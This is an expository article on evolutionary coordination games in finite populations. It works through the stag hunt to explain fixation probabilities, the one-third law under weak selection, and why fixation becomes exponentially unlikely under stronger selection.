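# Strong and weak selection in evolutionary coordination games: why a mutant favoured under weak selection can be opposed when selection is stronger

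## Coordination games in finite populations and two meanings of "favoured"

Evolutionary game theory is the study of how strategies spread through a population when the success of each strategy depends on how many others use it. Individuals play a game, and strategies that earn higher payoffs become more common because their carriers leave more offspring or because others imitate them. John Maynard Smith and George Price brought the approach into biology in the 1970s, and researchers now also use it to model cultural change.

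In a coordination game, each strategy is the best reply to itself, so a player does best by doing what most others already do. *Fixation probabilities for multi-allele Moran dynamics with weak selection* (2026) gives two examples from nature. Yeast cells that produce invertase, an enzyme that breaks down sugar, gain from it only once producers exceed a critical frequency. In a fish school, the benefit of fleeing early depends strongly on how many neighbours flee too. A new strategy starts at a disadvantage in such a population, even if everyone would be better off using it.

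The running example is a stag hunt, a standard coordination game, in a population of 100. Two players who both hunt stag (strategy A) earn 4 each. A stag hunter whose partner hunts hare (strategy B) earns 0, and a hare hunter earns 1 whatever the partner does. Suppose that everyone hunts hare and one individual switches to stag. The chance that this mutant's strategy takes over the population depends on how strongly payoffs affect who imitates whom. If payoffs have no effect, the chance is 1 in 100. If they have a small effect, it rises to 1.12 in 100. If the effect is a hundred times stronger, it drops to about 1 in 4.9 million.

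### The payoff matrix and the threshold

Four numbers describe any game with two strategies:

| | against A | against B |
|---|---|---|
| A earns | a = 4 | b = 0 |
| B earns | c = 1 | d = 1 |

The game is a coordination game if a > c and d > b. In a very large population where a fraction x plays A, an A player earns ax + b(1 − x) on average and a B player earns cx + d(1 − x). The two are equal at the threshold frequency

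$$x^* = \frac{d-b}{a-b-c+d}.$$

Strategy A earns more than B when A's share of the population is above x\*, and less when it is below. In the stag hunt x\* = 1/4, so hunting stag earns the higher payoff when more than a quarter of the population does it.

The threshold x\* can be very low. *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, 2004) studies a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between players who always defect and players who use tit-for-tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. With its payoffs and ten rounds per encounter, the matrix is a = 30, b = 9, c = 14, d = 10. This is a coordination game with x\* = 1/17, about 6%. Players earn much more when everyone reciprocates than when everyone defects, but a single reciprocator among defectors earns less than they do.

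The classical model of such a population is the replicator equation, which treats the population as infinite and its change as deterministic:

$$\dot{x} = x(1-x)\,[(a-b-c+d)\,x + b - d].$$

In the stag hunt the right-hand side is x(1 − x)(4x − 1). It is negative for every x between 0 and 1/4, so a rare mutant strategy always dies out. Selection intensity, meaning how strongly payoffs affect reproduction or imitation, does not change this because, as Nowak and colleagues point out, it cancels out of the deterministic dynamics.

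This still holds when one derives the infinite-population equation from particular rules of reproduction or imitation. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, derived the standard replicator equation from a rule of local imitation, and a version divided by average fitness from the Moran process (defined below). *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) notes that under the second version, change is faster when average fitness is lower. For the Fermi process (also defined below), Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, found that the payoff difference enters through a hyperbolic tangent, which always has the same sign as the difference. In all of these, the speed varies but the direction of change at each x stays the same. An infinite-population model therefore cannot produce the rise and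 fall in the stag hunter's chances.

### A finite population, one step at a time

In a population of N individuals, chance affects which strategy spreads. Let j be the number of A players. At each step j goes up by one, goes down by one or stays the same, so the process is a birth-death process. Without further mutation, the states j = 0 and j = N are absorbing, because nothing changes once everyone plays the same strategy. The population always reaches one of these states eventually. When it reaches j = N, strategy A has gone to fixation.

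Nobody plays against themselves, so an A player has j − 1 potential partners who play A and N − j who play B. The average payoffs are

$$\pi_A(j)=\frac{a(j-1)+b(N-j)}{N-1}, \qquad \pi_B(j)=\frac{cj+d(N-j-1)}{N-1}.$$

In the stag hunt with N = 100 and j stag hunters, a stag hunter earns 4(j − 1)/99 and a hare hunter earns 1. A stag hunter therefore earns 0.97 when j = 25 and 1.01 when j = 26. The two payoffs are equal at j = 25.75 rather than at exactly 25.

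Two update rules turn payoffs into change. In the Moran process one individual reproduces, with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random member of the population. Fitness here is a baseline plus payoff, 1 − w + wπ, with the intensity w between 0 and 1. The probabilities of gaining and losing one A player are

$$T_j^+=\frac{j f_A}{j f_A+(N-j)f_B}\cdot\frac{N-j}{N}, \qquad T_j^-=\frac{(N-j) f_B}{j f_A+(N-j)f_B}\cdot\frac{j}{N}.$$

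In the Fermi process one individual compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen other and copies the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β × payoff difference)), where the difference is the other's payoff minus its own. The probabilities are

$$T_j^{\pm}=\frac{j}{N}\cdot\frac{N-j}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{\mp\beta(\pi_A-\pi_B)}}.$$

The intensity β can be any positive number. At β = 0 individuals copy each other with probability 1/2, and as β grows they copy almost only those who earn more. For example, a lone stag hunter earns 0 among hare hunters earning 1. At β = 1, a hare hunter who compares itself with the stag hunter copies it 27% of the time, while the stag hunter copies a hare hunter 73% of the time. A disadvantaged strategy can spread only because individuals sometimes copy those who earn less.

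Under the Moran rule at w = 1, the lone stag hunter has fitness zero and never reproduces, so its fixation probability is exactly zero. Some general results on the Moran process exclude such cases by assuming that all payoffs are positive. *Fixation probabilities for the Moran process in evolutionary games with two strategies* (Souza, Ferreira and Neves, 2018) makes this assumption, and its theorems apply to b = 0 only when w is below 1.

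The same value of β can mean weak selection in one paper and strong selection in another, because some papers average a player's payoffs over all encounters while others, such as Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco's, add them up. Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2013), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogeneous Structures*, showed that when everyone has the same number of interactions, summing instead of averaging only multiplies the selection strength by that number. In a population of 100 where everyone plays everyone else, β = 1 with averaged payoffs corresponds to β of about 0.01 with summed payoffs.

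### The fixation probability

The chance that a single A mutant takes over a population of B players has an exact formula, which Traulsen and Hauert (2009), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, derive as follows. Let φ_j be the probability that A eventually takes over when there are currently j A players, so that φ_0 = 0 and φ_N = 1. One step from state j leads to j − 1, j or j + 1, so φ_j must equal the average of A's chances in those three states, weighted by the probability of each step. Subtracting φ_j from both sides and rearranging leaves

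$$T_j^+(\phi_{j+1}-\phi_j)=T_j^-(\phi_j-\phi_{j-1}).$$

Write y_j = φ_j − φ_{j−1} for the gain in A's chances from having j players instead of j − 1, and γ_j = T_j^−/T_j^+ for the ratio of the two step probabilities. Then y_{j+1} = γ_j y_j. The first gain y_1 is φ_1, which is the fixation probability ρ_A, and each later gain is ρ_A times a product of γ's. All N gains together must add up to φ_N − φ_0 = 1. Solving for ρ_A gives

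$$\rho_A=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\prod_{j=1}^{k}\gamma_j}.$$

φ climbs from 0 to 1 in N steps, and the first step is ρ_A. Where A players earn less than B players, γ_j exceeds 1 and each step is larger than the one before it. The steps sum to 1, so large later steps make ρ_A small.

The formula depends only on the ratio γ_j, so how often the population stays unchanged does not affect the result. For the Moran process γ_j = f_B/f_A, and for the Fermi process γ_j = exp(−β(π_A − π_B)).

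If payoffs make no difference, every γ_j is 1, so the sum has N − 1 terms equal to 1 and ρ_A = 1/N. Symmetry gives the same result, because the whole population eventually descends from one individual, and each of the N individuals is equally likely to be that ancestor.

For the stag hunt under the Fermi rule, the product of the first k ratios is exp(βk(101 − 2k)/99). At β = 1, it rises from 1 to about 392,000 at k = 25 and then falls, and the denominator of ρ_A is 4.9 million. At β = 0.01, the product never exceeds 1.14, and for k above 50 it falls below 1, eventually by more than it had risen above 1. The denominator is then 89.3, below its neutral value of 100, and ρ_A is 1.12%.

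The threshold reappears when the same calculation is run from other starting points. At β = 1, stag hunters take over with a probability of about 0.08% if there are ten of them at the start, 52% if there are twenty-six and 99.8% if there are forty, compared with 10%, 26% and 40% under neutrality. Chalub and Souza (2025), in *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics*, describe this as the general pattern, in which an unstable equilibrium of the replicator equation corresponds to a sharp jump in the fixation probability in a large finite population.

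### Above neutral, or above the rival

"Selection favours A" can mean either that A's fixation probability, ρ_A, exceeds that of a neutral mutant or that it exceeds that of the competing strategy. Gokhale and Traulsen (2014) treat these as separate questions in *Evolutionary multiplayer games*.

Nowak and colleagues compared ρ_A with 1/N, the fixation probability of a neutral mutant. A is favoured over neutral if ρ_A > 1/N, and selection opposes its fixation if ρ_A < 1/N. If each individual mutates with probability u, a population of B players produces Nu mutants of type A per unit of time, and each takes over with probability ρ_A. The population therefore switches to A at the rate Nuρ_A. For neutral mutants, ρ_A = 1/N, so this rate is u for any population size. Payoffs therefore speed up the change from B to A if ρ_A > 1/N and slow it down if ρ_A < 1/N.

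The other yardstick compares ρ_A with ρ_B, the fixation probability of a single B mutant among A players. In the staircase, ρ_B is the height of the top step, so

$$\frac{\rho_B}{\rho_A}=\prod_{j=1}^{N-1}\gamma_j.$$

A is favoured over the rival if this product is below 1. The comparison matters when mutations in both directions keep arriving, but rarely. The population then spends nearly all its time in one uniform state or the other, and if both mutations are equally likely, the share of time it spends at all-A is ρ_A/(ρ_A + ρ_B). *A mathematical formalism for natural selection with arbitrary spatial and genetic structure* (2018) proves for a very general class of models that, in the limit of rare mutation, ρ_A > ρ_B exactly when A is more frequent in the long run than mutation alone would make it. That paper calls such a strategy "favored by selection", a phrase others use for ρ_A > 1/N.

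In the stag hunt the two yardsticks part company as β rises:

| β | ρ_A | ρ_B | against neutral (1%) | against the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.015% | 0.92% | favoured | favoured |
| 0.01 | 1.12% | 0.42% | favoured | favoured |
| 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴⁹ | opposed | favoured |

At β = 1, a stag mutant is about 49,000 times less likely to fix than a neutral mutant, yet in the very long run the population spends almost all its time hunting stag. On average, 4.9 million stag mutants arise before one takes over a population of hare hunters, while more than 10⁴⁸ hare mutants arise before one takes over a population of stag hunters. "Favoured in the long run" therefore has practical meaning only if the population lasts long enough to see the first switch.

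In a coordination game, being favoured over neutral is a stricter condition than being favoured over the rival strategy. The steps of the staircase first grow and then shrink, because A earns less than B when rare and more when common, so the lowest step is at one of the two ends. If the bottom and top steps were both higher than 1/N, all N steps would be, and they would add up to more than 1. So at most one of the two strategies can be favoured over neutral, and that strategy is also favoured over its rival. A strategy can be favoured over its rival without being favoured over neutral, as the bottom row of the table shows. Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues (2004) proved the result for the Moran process in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, and say that selection opposes change when both strategies fall below 1/N. *Multiplayer social dilemmas in completely mixed populations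 and networks of mixing communities* calls the same case bi-stability. This term can be confusing, because the stag hunt is bistable in the replicator sense at every β, while both of its fixation probabilities lie below 1/N only when β is large enough. Recent work such as *Evolutionary Dynamics of Variable Games in Structured Populations* (2026) avoids the problem by deriving separate conditions for ρ_A > 1/N, ρ_B > 1/N and ρ_A > ρ_B.

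### Invasion and replacement

Biologists traditionally tested a new mutant by asking whether it does better than the residents while it is rare, which differs from both of these criteria. Taylor and colleagues say that selection favours A *invading* B if a single A player has higher fitness than the B players around it, and that selection favours A *replacing* B if ρ_A > 1/N. Invasion therefore depends only on the state j = 1, while replacement depends on every state from 1 to N − 1.

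A single A player earns b, and each resident earns (c + d(N − 2))/(N − 1). As N grows, the residents' payoff approaches d, which is greater than b in a coordination game, so the mutant always fails the invasion test in a large enough population. It can pass in a small one. With N = 2, for example, it passes if b > c. In the stag hunt, the mutant earns 0 and each resident earns 1, so the mutant fails at every population size.

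Selection can oppose a mutant's invasion and still favour its fixation. Taylor and colleagues give a coordination game with a = 2.9, b = 1.8, c = 2.2 and d = 2, where a lone A player is less fit than the residents at every population size. When fitness equals payoff, ρ_A nevertheless exceeds 1/N for every N from 10 to 76, and is below 1/N from N = 77 on. The same can happen in other games. *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models* constructs snowdrift-type games, with several players contributing to a shared benefit, in which selection opposes a mutant's invasion but favours its fixation.

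Because the two tests can disagree, Nowak and colleagues required both in their definition of evolutionary stability for finite populations. A resident strategy is ESS_N, an evolutionarily stable strategy at population size N, if selection opposes both the invasion and the fixation of the mutant. *More can be better* (Pires and Broom, 2022) calls opposition to invasion the equilibrium condition and opposition to fixation the stability condition. Under the Fermi process, hare hunting in the population of 100 meets the invasion condition at every positive β. It fails the fixation condition at β = 0.01, where a stag hunter fixes more often than a neutral mutant, but meets it at β = 1. The one-third law predicts the result under very weak selection from x\* alone. In a large population, A fixes more often than a neutral mutant if x\* is below 1/3, and here x\* is 1/4. As β increases, ρ_A falls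 below 1/N near β = 0.06.

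## The weak-selection limit and the one-third law

The one-third law describes how very weak selection affects the fixation probability ρ_A. At β = 0, ρ_A is exactly 1/N, and the sign of its slope there determines whether it rises or falls as β increases from zero. Nowak and colleagues derived this sign for the Moran process in 2004. The Fermi process gives the same answer with less algebra, because its products of step ratios become sums.

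### From the exact formula to the law

Write Δ_j = π_A(j) − π_B(j) for the payoff advantage of A when j individuals play it. It is linear in j:

$$\Delta_j = uj+v,\qquad u=\frac{a-b-c+d}{N-1},\qquad v=\frac{N(b-d)-a+d}{N-1}.$$

In the stag hunt with N = 100, Δ_j = (4j − 103)/99, which rises from −1 when there is one stag hunter to almost +3 when there is one hare hunter.

Under the Fermi rule γ_j = exp(−βΔ_j), so the product of the first k ratios is exp(−β(Δ_1 + … + Δ_k)). If the exponent is much smaller than 1 in size, one can replace e^(−z) by 1 − z:

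$$\prod_{j=1}^{k}\gamma_j\approx 1-\beta\sum_{j=1}^{k}\Delta_j.$$

The denominator of ρ_A is 1 plus the sum of these products over k from 1 to N − 1. The ones add up to N. Each Δ_j appears in every product with k ≥ j, and there are N − j of those, so

$$\frac{1}{\rho_A}\approx N-\beta\sum_{j=1}^{N-1}(N-j)\,\Delta_j.$$

Two standard sums finish the calculation: the numbers N − j add up to N(N − 1)/2, and the numbers j(N − j) add up to N(N − 1)(N + 1)/6. Inserting them, and using 1/(N − z) ≈ 1/N + z/N² for small z, gives the expansion in Wu, Altrock and colleagues (2010), *Universality of weak selection*:

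$$\rho_A\approx\frac1N+\beta\,\frac{(N-1)\,[(N+1)u+3v]}{6N}.$$

With u and v written out in payoffs, this becomes

$$\rho_A\approx\frac1N+\frac{\beta}{6N}\Big[N(a+2b-c-2d)-(2a+b+c-4d)\Big].$$

Sufficiently weak selection therefore favours A over neutral if

$$N(a+2b-c-2d)>2a+b+c-4d.$$

The right-hand side does not depend on N, so in a large population the inequality holds when the bracket on the left is positive, that is, when a + 2b > c + 2d. This rearranges to a − c > 2(d − b). Since x\* = (d − b)/((a − c) + (d − b)), the condition is equivalent to x\* < 1/3 in a coordination game.

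In the stag hunt a + 2b is 4 and c + 2d is 3, so the condition holds. With N = 100 the finite-population version reads 100 > 5, and the slope is 95/600:

$$\rho_A\approx 0.01+0.158\,\beta.$$

At β = 0.001 this predicts 1.016%, and the exact value is 1.015%.

Swapping the roles of the strategies gives the condition for a B mutant among A players, which is x\* > 2/3. Together with the one-third law and risk dominance (x\* < 1/2), this condition divides coordination games into four ranges, which Traulsen and Hauert list. Changing only the payoff a that two stag hunters earn can move the stag hunt through all four, because x\* = 1/a. The table applies to very weak selection in a large population.

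| Payoff a | x\* | Stag mutant among hare hunters | Hare mutant among stag hunters | More likely to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 3 | below 1/3 | favoured over neutral | opposed | stag |
| 2 to 3 | 1/3 to 1/2 | opposed | opposed | stag |
| 1.5 to 2 | 1/2 to 2/3 | opposed | opposed | hare |
| 1 to 1.5 | above 2/3 | opposed | favoured over neutral | hare |

When a = 2.5, a population of stag hunters earns 2.5 times as much as a population of hare hunters, but selection opposes a stag mutant no matter how weak the selection is.

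Economists call a strategy A p-dominant if it is the better reply whenever the opponent plays A with probability above p. Risk dominance is 1/2-dominance. In *The one-third law of evolutionary dynamics*, Ohtsuki, Bordalo and Nowak (2007) restate the law in these terms: under weak selection, a 1/3-dominant strategy has an advantage in taking over the population.

### Small populations and ties

The right-hand side of the finite-population condition matters when N is small. In the stag hunt the condition is N > 5, so the population must have at least six members. The stag mutant is at a disadvantage in small groups because individuals don't play against themselves. When two of four individuals hunt stag, stag hunters make up half of the group, but each meets the other in only one of three encounters.

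Nowak and colleagues calculate that, in a population of three playing either tit-for-tat or always defect, weak selection favours tit-for-tat over a neutral mutant only if an encounter lasts more than 10.5 rounds on average. The threshold falls to 6.75 rounds in a population of four and to three rounds in a large population. At N = 2 the condition becomes b > c for any game, because the two individuals play only each other and the mutant has to earn more than its opponent.

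The same inequality, b > c, determines whether weak selection favours A when a + 2b = c + 2d, where x\* is exactly 1/3. The terms that grow with N then cancel, and the slope of ρ_A is (b − c)/(2N). In the stag hunt with a = 3, which meets this condition, the slope at N = 100 is −0.005, so selection opposes the stag mutant, but the effect is about thirty times smaller than for a = 4. Pawlowitsch and Bomze (2008) treat these ties in *One-third rules with equality* as a separate problem that requires second-order conditions for evolutionary stability.

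### Where the one third comes from

In the derivation, the payoff advantage in state j carries the weight N − j. Ohtsuki and colleagues showed that this weight is proportional to how often an invasion passes through state j.

They start from a neutral mutant in the Moran process. Before the mutant's line dies out or takes over, the population spends N/j time steps on average in state j. Most of those steps change nothing: when j = 1, for example, a B player usually replaces another B player. A step changes the number of A players with probability 2j(N − j)/N². Multiplying the two gives the average number of steps that change the population's composition from state j:

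$$\frac Nj\cdot\frac{2j(N-j)}{N^2}=\frac{2(N-j)}{N}.$$

In a population of 100, a neutral mutation that starts in one individual spends 1.98 steps at j = 1, one step at j = 50 and 0.02 steps at j = 99, averaged over all attempts and counting only steps that change the number of mutants, j. Half of the attempts end at the first such step, but the few that reach high j spend many steps there.

The average of j with these weights is (N + 1)/3, or 33.7 in a population of 100. Payoffs are linear in j, so a strategy's average payoff over an invasion attempt equals its payoff at this average j. In a large population, both strategies meet B players twice as often as A players on average, so an A player earns (a + 2b)/3 and a B player earns (c + 2d)/3. Weak selection changes the path so little that the neutral averages remain correct to first order, so an A mutant does better than a neutral one if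 A's average payoff is higher than B's. The slope of ρ_A is A's average payoff advantage times (N − 1)/(2N).

For the stag hunt, the average payoffs are 1.32 for stag hunters and 1 for hare hunters, and multiplying the difference of 0.32 by 0.495 again gives the slope of 0.158. The population makes 44% of its composition-changing steps while it has 25 or fewer stag hunters, when hunting stag has the lower payoff. Those steps contribute −0.24 to the stag hunters' average advantage. The other 56% contribute +0.56, because stag hunters' advantage when they are common is much larger than their disadvantage when they are rare.

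*Populations under frequency-dependent selection and genetic drift* (Pfaffelhuber and Vogt, 2012) re-derives the one-third law from the ancestry of sampled individuals. Selection matters only when an A player competes with a B player, and the payoff of each depends on a third individual, the partner. If we trace all three ancestral lines back to the moment when the mutant appeared, the two competitors' lines must still be separate, or both would play the same strategy. The partner's line has joined the A player's line, joined the B player's line, or stayed separate from both. In a large population, any two lines are equally likely to merge at any moment, so the three cases have equal weight when averaged over the whole process. The partner plays A only in the first case, because a separate line almost certainly leads back to a resident.

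This argument also covers invasions that start from more than one mutant. If a fraction x of the population plays A at the start, a separate line leads back to an A player with probability x, so the partner plays A with weight 1/3 + x/3. Pfaffelhuber and Wakolbinger (2018), in *Fixation probabilities and hitting times for low levels of frequency-dependent selection*, proved the corresponding result that weak selection raises A's fixation probability above its neutral value x exactly when A has the advantage at frequency (1 + x)/3. In a stag hunt with a = 2.9, the threshold x\* is about 0.345. Weak selection then opposes a single stag hunter among 99 hare hunters but favours a group of ten, for which (1 + x)/3 is 0.367.

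If payoffs are not linear in the frequency of A, no single frequency decides the outcome. Ohtsuki and colleagues show that in a large population the condition is then

$$\int_0^1(1-x)\,[\pi_A(x)-\pi_B(x)]\,dx>0.$$

Suppose that A earns 1 less than B when fewer than half of the population play A, and G more than B otherwise. The yeast cells are roughly like this, since they profit from their enzyme only above a critical frequency. The integral gives weight 3/8 to frequencies below one half and 1/8 to those above, so weak selection favours the mutant if G exceeds 3, even though A earns less than B at frequency 1/3. For linear payoffs, the integral reduces to the one-third law.

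### How general the law is

The derivation above used one property of the Fermi process, that for small β the ratio γ_j is 1 minus a constant times the payoff difference. Many other rules share this property. The Moran process with fitness 1 − w + wπ has γ_j ≈ 1 − w(π_A − π_B), so its first-order formula is the same with w in place of β. Wu and colleagues also examined rules in which an individual copies another with a probability g that rises smoothly with the payoff difference. For these rules, the slope of ρ_A is the Fermi slope times 2g′(0)/g(0), which is positive whenever g′(0) > 0 and g(0) > 0. Switching to such a rule therefore has the same first-order effect as rescaling β, and the condition x\* < 1/3 does not change. Rules whose first-order response to a payoff difference is zero can break the law even under the weakest selection, as a later section explains.

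In the Wright–Fisher process the whole population reproduces at once, and the next generation is a random sample of N offspring, weighted by their parents' fitness. The number of A players can change by any amount in one generation, so the exact formula for ρ_A no longer applies. Imhof and Nowak proved in 2006 that the one-third law still holds. Ohtsuki and colleagues explain why by counting visits again. The population makes 4(N − j)/N composition-changing steps in state j, twice as many as in the Moran process, but the proportions between states are the same.

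Lessard and Ladret (2007) gave the most general proof of the one-third law, which covers every process in the domain of Kingman's coalescent. A coalescent is a model of ancestry that follows the lines of a few sampled individuals back in time until they meet in a common ancestor. In Kingman's version, lines merge only two at a time, and every pair merges at the same rate. The proof concerns models in which the population size is constant and, without selection, every individual has the same prospects of leaving offspring. For the ancestry in such a model to approach Kingman's coalescent as the population grows, mergers of three or more lines at once must become negligible compared with mergers of two (Berestycki, 2009, *Recent progress in coalescent theory*).

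This requirement excludes populations in which one parent can produce a sizeable share of the next generation. In such populations, the ancestral lines of the two competitors and the partner may all merge in one step, so the three cases in the ancestry argument no longer have equal weight and the critical frequency need not be one third.

The law also survives for some games on networks if one modifies the payoff matrix, a matter for the section on population structure.

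### Three competing types

With more than two strategies, the exact formula is no longer available because the population can move in more than one direction. *Fixation probabilities for multi-allele Moran dynamics with weak selection* (2026) extends the first-order result to any number of types in a Moran process. The method treats the frequencies as continuous and starts from the neutral solution, in which each type fixes with a probability equal to its current frequency. It then solves for the first correction, which is a polynomial in the frequencies whenever fitness is also a polynomial in them. For three types in a population of 100, an exact calculation has 4,851 unknowns. If fitness is linear in the frequencies, the new method has at most nine at any population size.

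One of the paper's examples is a coordination game in which type i earns s_i times its own share x_i and nothing from meeting the other types. The fixation probability of type 1 is

$$\phi_1\approx x_1+\frac{Nx_1}{6}\Big[s_1(1-x_1^2)-s_2x_2(1+x_2)-s_3x_3(1+x_3)\Big].$$

The formula agrees closely with simulations of a million runs per starting point. For a rare type-1 mutant among residents all of type 3, the bracket is positive if s_1 > 2s_3, which is the one-third law for this game. If the residents are split evenly between types 2 and 3, with s_2 = s_3 = s, the condition is s_1 > 1.5s. A mutant among divided residents therefore needs a smaller advantage, since each resident type coordinates with only half the population.

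### What the limit assumes

The derivation replaced exp(−β(Δ_1 + … + Δ_k)) by a straight line, and for that the whole exponent has to be small. The exponent contains up to N − 1 payoff differences. Weak selection in the sense of the one-third law therefore means that N times the intensity is far below 1, if payoff differences are of order 1. A small intensity is not enough. In the stag hunt with N = 100:

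| β | Nβ | Chance that a hare hunter copies a lone stag hunter when comparing | ρ_A, first order | ρ_A, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 49.98% | 1.016% | 1.015% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 49.75% | 1.16% | 1.12% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 47.5% | 2.6% | 0.74% |
| 1 | 100 | 26.9% | 16.8% | 0.00002% |

At β = 0.1, payoffs hardly affect any single decision, since a hare hunter copies the stag hunter 47.5% of the time instead of 50%. But an invasion consists of many such decisions and the small biases add up, so the first-order formula is wrong even about the direction of the effect. At β = 0.01 the direction is right, but the formula overstates the mutant's gain by about a third. The next term in the expansion, −3.9β², has the opposite sign and accounts for most of the error.

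The one-third law is accurate only when Nβ is far below 1, so the effect it describes is small. In a large population, the mutant's fixation probability differs from 1/N by a fraction of about Nβ(a + 2b − c − 2d)/6. At β = 0.001, the stag mutant is only 1.5% more likely to fix than a neutral one. Ohtsuki and colleagues point out that measuring a fixation probability directly would mean repeating an invasion about as many times as there are individuals, which is not feasible in practice, whereas using the law only requires measuring fitness with A at one third of a large population. Because the effect is so small, direct measurement would take even more repetitions than they suggest. Telling a fixation probability of 1.12% from one of 1% takes some 28,000 attempts, even if one accepts a difference of two standard errors as proof.

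One direction of the law also holds outside the limit. Under the Fermi rule, if the first-order slope is zero or negative, ρ_A is below 1/N at every positive β, because 1/ρ_A is a sum of N exponentials and the average of several exponentials is never less than the exponential of their average exponent. For large populations, Ohtsuki and colleagues state that a mutant with x\* above 1/3 never has an advantage at small intensities, whatever the value of Nw. An x\* below 1/3 is thus necessary for an advantage at any of these intensities, but it is sufficient only when N times the intensity is far below 1.

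Whether a given β counts as weak thus depends on population size. With β = 0.001, the stag mutant fixes slightly more often than a neutral one in a population of 100. In a population of 10,000, the same β gives Nβ = 10, and the mutant fixes about 23% less often than a neutral one. For the same reason, the result depends on the order in which one takes the limits of large N and small β, as the section on large populations shows.

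## Why fixation becomes exponentially unlikely under finite selection

At β = 1, a lone stag hunter has a 1 in 4.9 million chance of taking over a population of 99 hare hunters, but the first-order formula gives 16.8%. The formula fails because an invasion has to pass through 25 states in which stag hunters earn less than hare hunters. The disadvantage in any one state is modest, but the odds against the mutant multiply from state to state.

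### How the odds multiply

When j individuals hunt stag, the next change in the population is γ_j times as likely to remove a stag hunter as to add one. Under the Fermi rule at β = 1, γ_j is 2.7 for a lone stag hunter, 1.7 for a group of thirteen and 1.03 for a group of twenty-five, and it is below 1 from twenty-six on. As the first section showed, the product of the first k of these ratios is exp(βk(101 − 2k)/99). Its logarithm peaks at k = 25, where it is 12.9β. At β = 1 the product there is about 392,000, the same as if each of the 25 ratios were about 1.67.

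The inverse of ρ_A is 1 plus the sum of these products over k from 1 to 99, so ρ_A is smaller than 1 divided by the largest product. The products for neighbouring values of k are nearly as large, and the sum is about 4.9 million, or roughly 12.5 times the largest product.

Doubling β doubles the logarithm and therefore squares the largest product. At β = 0.5 the largest product is 626 and ρ_A is about 9 in 100,000. At β = 1 it is 2 in 10 million. Doubling the population has almost the same effect, because twice as many states then lie below the threshold:

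| Population size N | Chance that one stag mutant takes over, β = 1 | Neutral mutant |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 50 |
| 100 | 1 in 4.9 million | 1 in 100 |
| 200 | 1 in 1.9 trillion | 1 in 200 |

Under the Fermi rule, the logarithm of the products is a parabola in k, so the products form a bell curve. The chance that k stag hunters take over is the sum of the first k terms (counting the initial 1) divided by the sum of all the terms, so it follows the cumulative normal distribution almost exactly. In the stag hunt with N = 100, this distribution has a mean of 25.75, the number of stag hunters at which the two strategies earn the same, and a standard deviation of 5/√β individuals. Traulsen and colleagues replaced the sums with integrals to obtain a closed formula of this kind, which holds for any intensity of selection and any initial number of mutants.

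At β = 1, a lone stag hunter is thus about five standard deviations below the threshold. In a population of 200 it is seven below, because the distance to the threshold grows in proportion to N and the standard deviation only in proportion to √N. According to the bell curve, ten stag hunters are about 3,700 times as likely to take over as one, whereas ten neutral mutants are only ten times as likely as one.

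### Why the states above the threshold hardly matter

The most that any advantage above the threshold could achieve is to make stag hunters certain to take over once there are 26 of them. Only the terms up to k = 25 would then remain in the sum, and they add up to 2.5 million. The mutant's chance would rise from 1 in 4.9 million to 1 in 2.5 million.

As the previous section showed, the states above the threshold count for more under very weak selection. All the products are then close to 1, so those that fall below 1 at high k can offset those that rise above 1 at low k. Under stronger selection the products near k = 25 are huge, and the products at high k cannot cancel them because they can shrink towards zero but cannot become negative.

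### The exponent B

The same reasoning applies to any coordination game in a large population. Let γ(x) be the ratio γ_j at frequency x = j/N. The logarithm of the largest product is a sum of about Nx\* terms ln γ, which is close to N times the integral

$$B=\int_0^{x^*}\ln\gamma(x)\,dx.$$

For the Moran process, γ(x) is the fitness of B players divided by that of A players. Fudenberg, Nowak and colleagues (2006), in *Evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations with strong selection and weak mutation*, proved that ρ_A then shrinks like N^(−1/2)e^(−NB). More exactly, there are two positive constants m and M, which do not depend on N, such that for every N from 2 upwards

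$$m\le \sqrt N\,e^{NB}\rho_A\le M.$$

The proof starts from the exact formula for 1/ρ_A, replaces each sum of logarithms with an integral, and shows that the resulting error changes 1/ρ_A by at most a constant factor. It then applies Laplace's method, which approximates an integral of e^(N·h(x)) by its contribution near the peak of h, here at x\*. The factor N^(−1/2) appears because the number of products close to the largest one grows like √N. In the stag hunt at β = 1, the sum is 12.5 times the largest product when N = 100 and 25 times when N = 400.

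A shorter argument in *The limits of weak selection and large population size* (Sample and Allen, 2016) shows that ρ_A goes to zero, but not how fast. It uses only the first ln N states of a Moran process in which fitness equals payoff. In a large population, γ_j is close to d/b in all of these states. Because d/b exceeds 1 in a coordination game, the products of the γ_j grow without limit and ρ_A goes to zero. These states guarantee only that 1/ρ_A grows at least as fast as a power of N. The exponential growth comes from the remaining states up to the threshold.

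The theorem of Fudenberg and colleagues requires all payoffs to be positive, so it covers the stag hunt only for w below 1. At w = 1 the integral B is 0.25, which would imply a fixation probability of order e^(−25) when N = 100, but the true probability is zero.

### What the benefit a can and cannot do

For the Fermi process, ln γ(x) is β times the payoff difference. It is a straight line that falls from β(d − b) at x = 0 to zero at x\*. The integral is the area of the triangle under this line:

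$$B=\frac{\beta\,(d-b)\,x^*}{2}=\frac{\beta\,(d-b)^2}{2\,(a-b-c+d)}.$$

In the stag hunt, B = β/8, so NB = 12.5β, close to the exact peak of 12.9β. For the Moran process, ln γ(x) is a curve instead of a line. The stag hunt has B = 0.077 under the Moran process with w = 0.5, compared with 0.0625 under the Fermi process with β = 0.5.

The payoff a, which two stag hunters earn together, affects the exponent only by setting how steeply the line falls and hence where it reaches zero. It doesn't affect the height of the triangle, d − b, which is what a mutant loses by meeting a resident. Two changes to the stag hunt show the difference. One doubles the reward for hunting stag together, and the other gives half a hare to a stag hunter who finds no partner.

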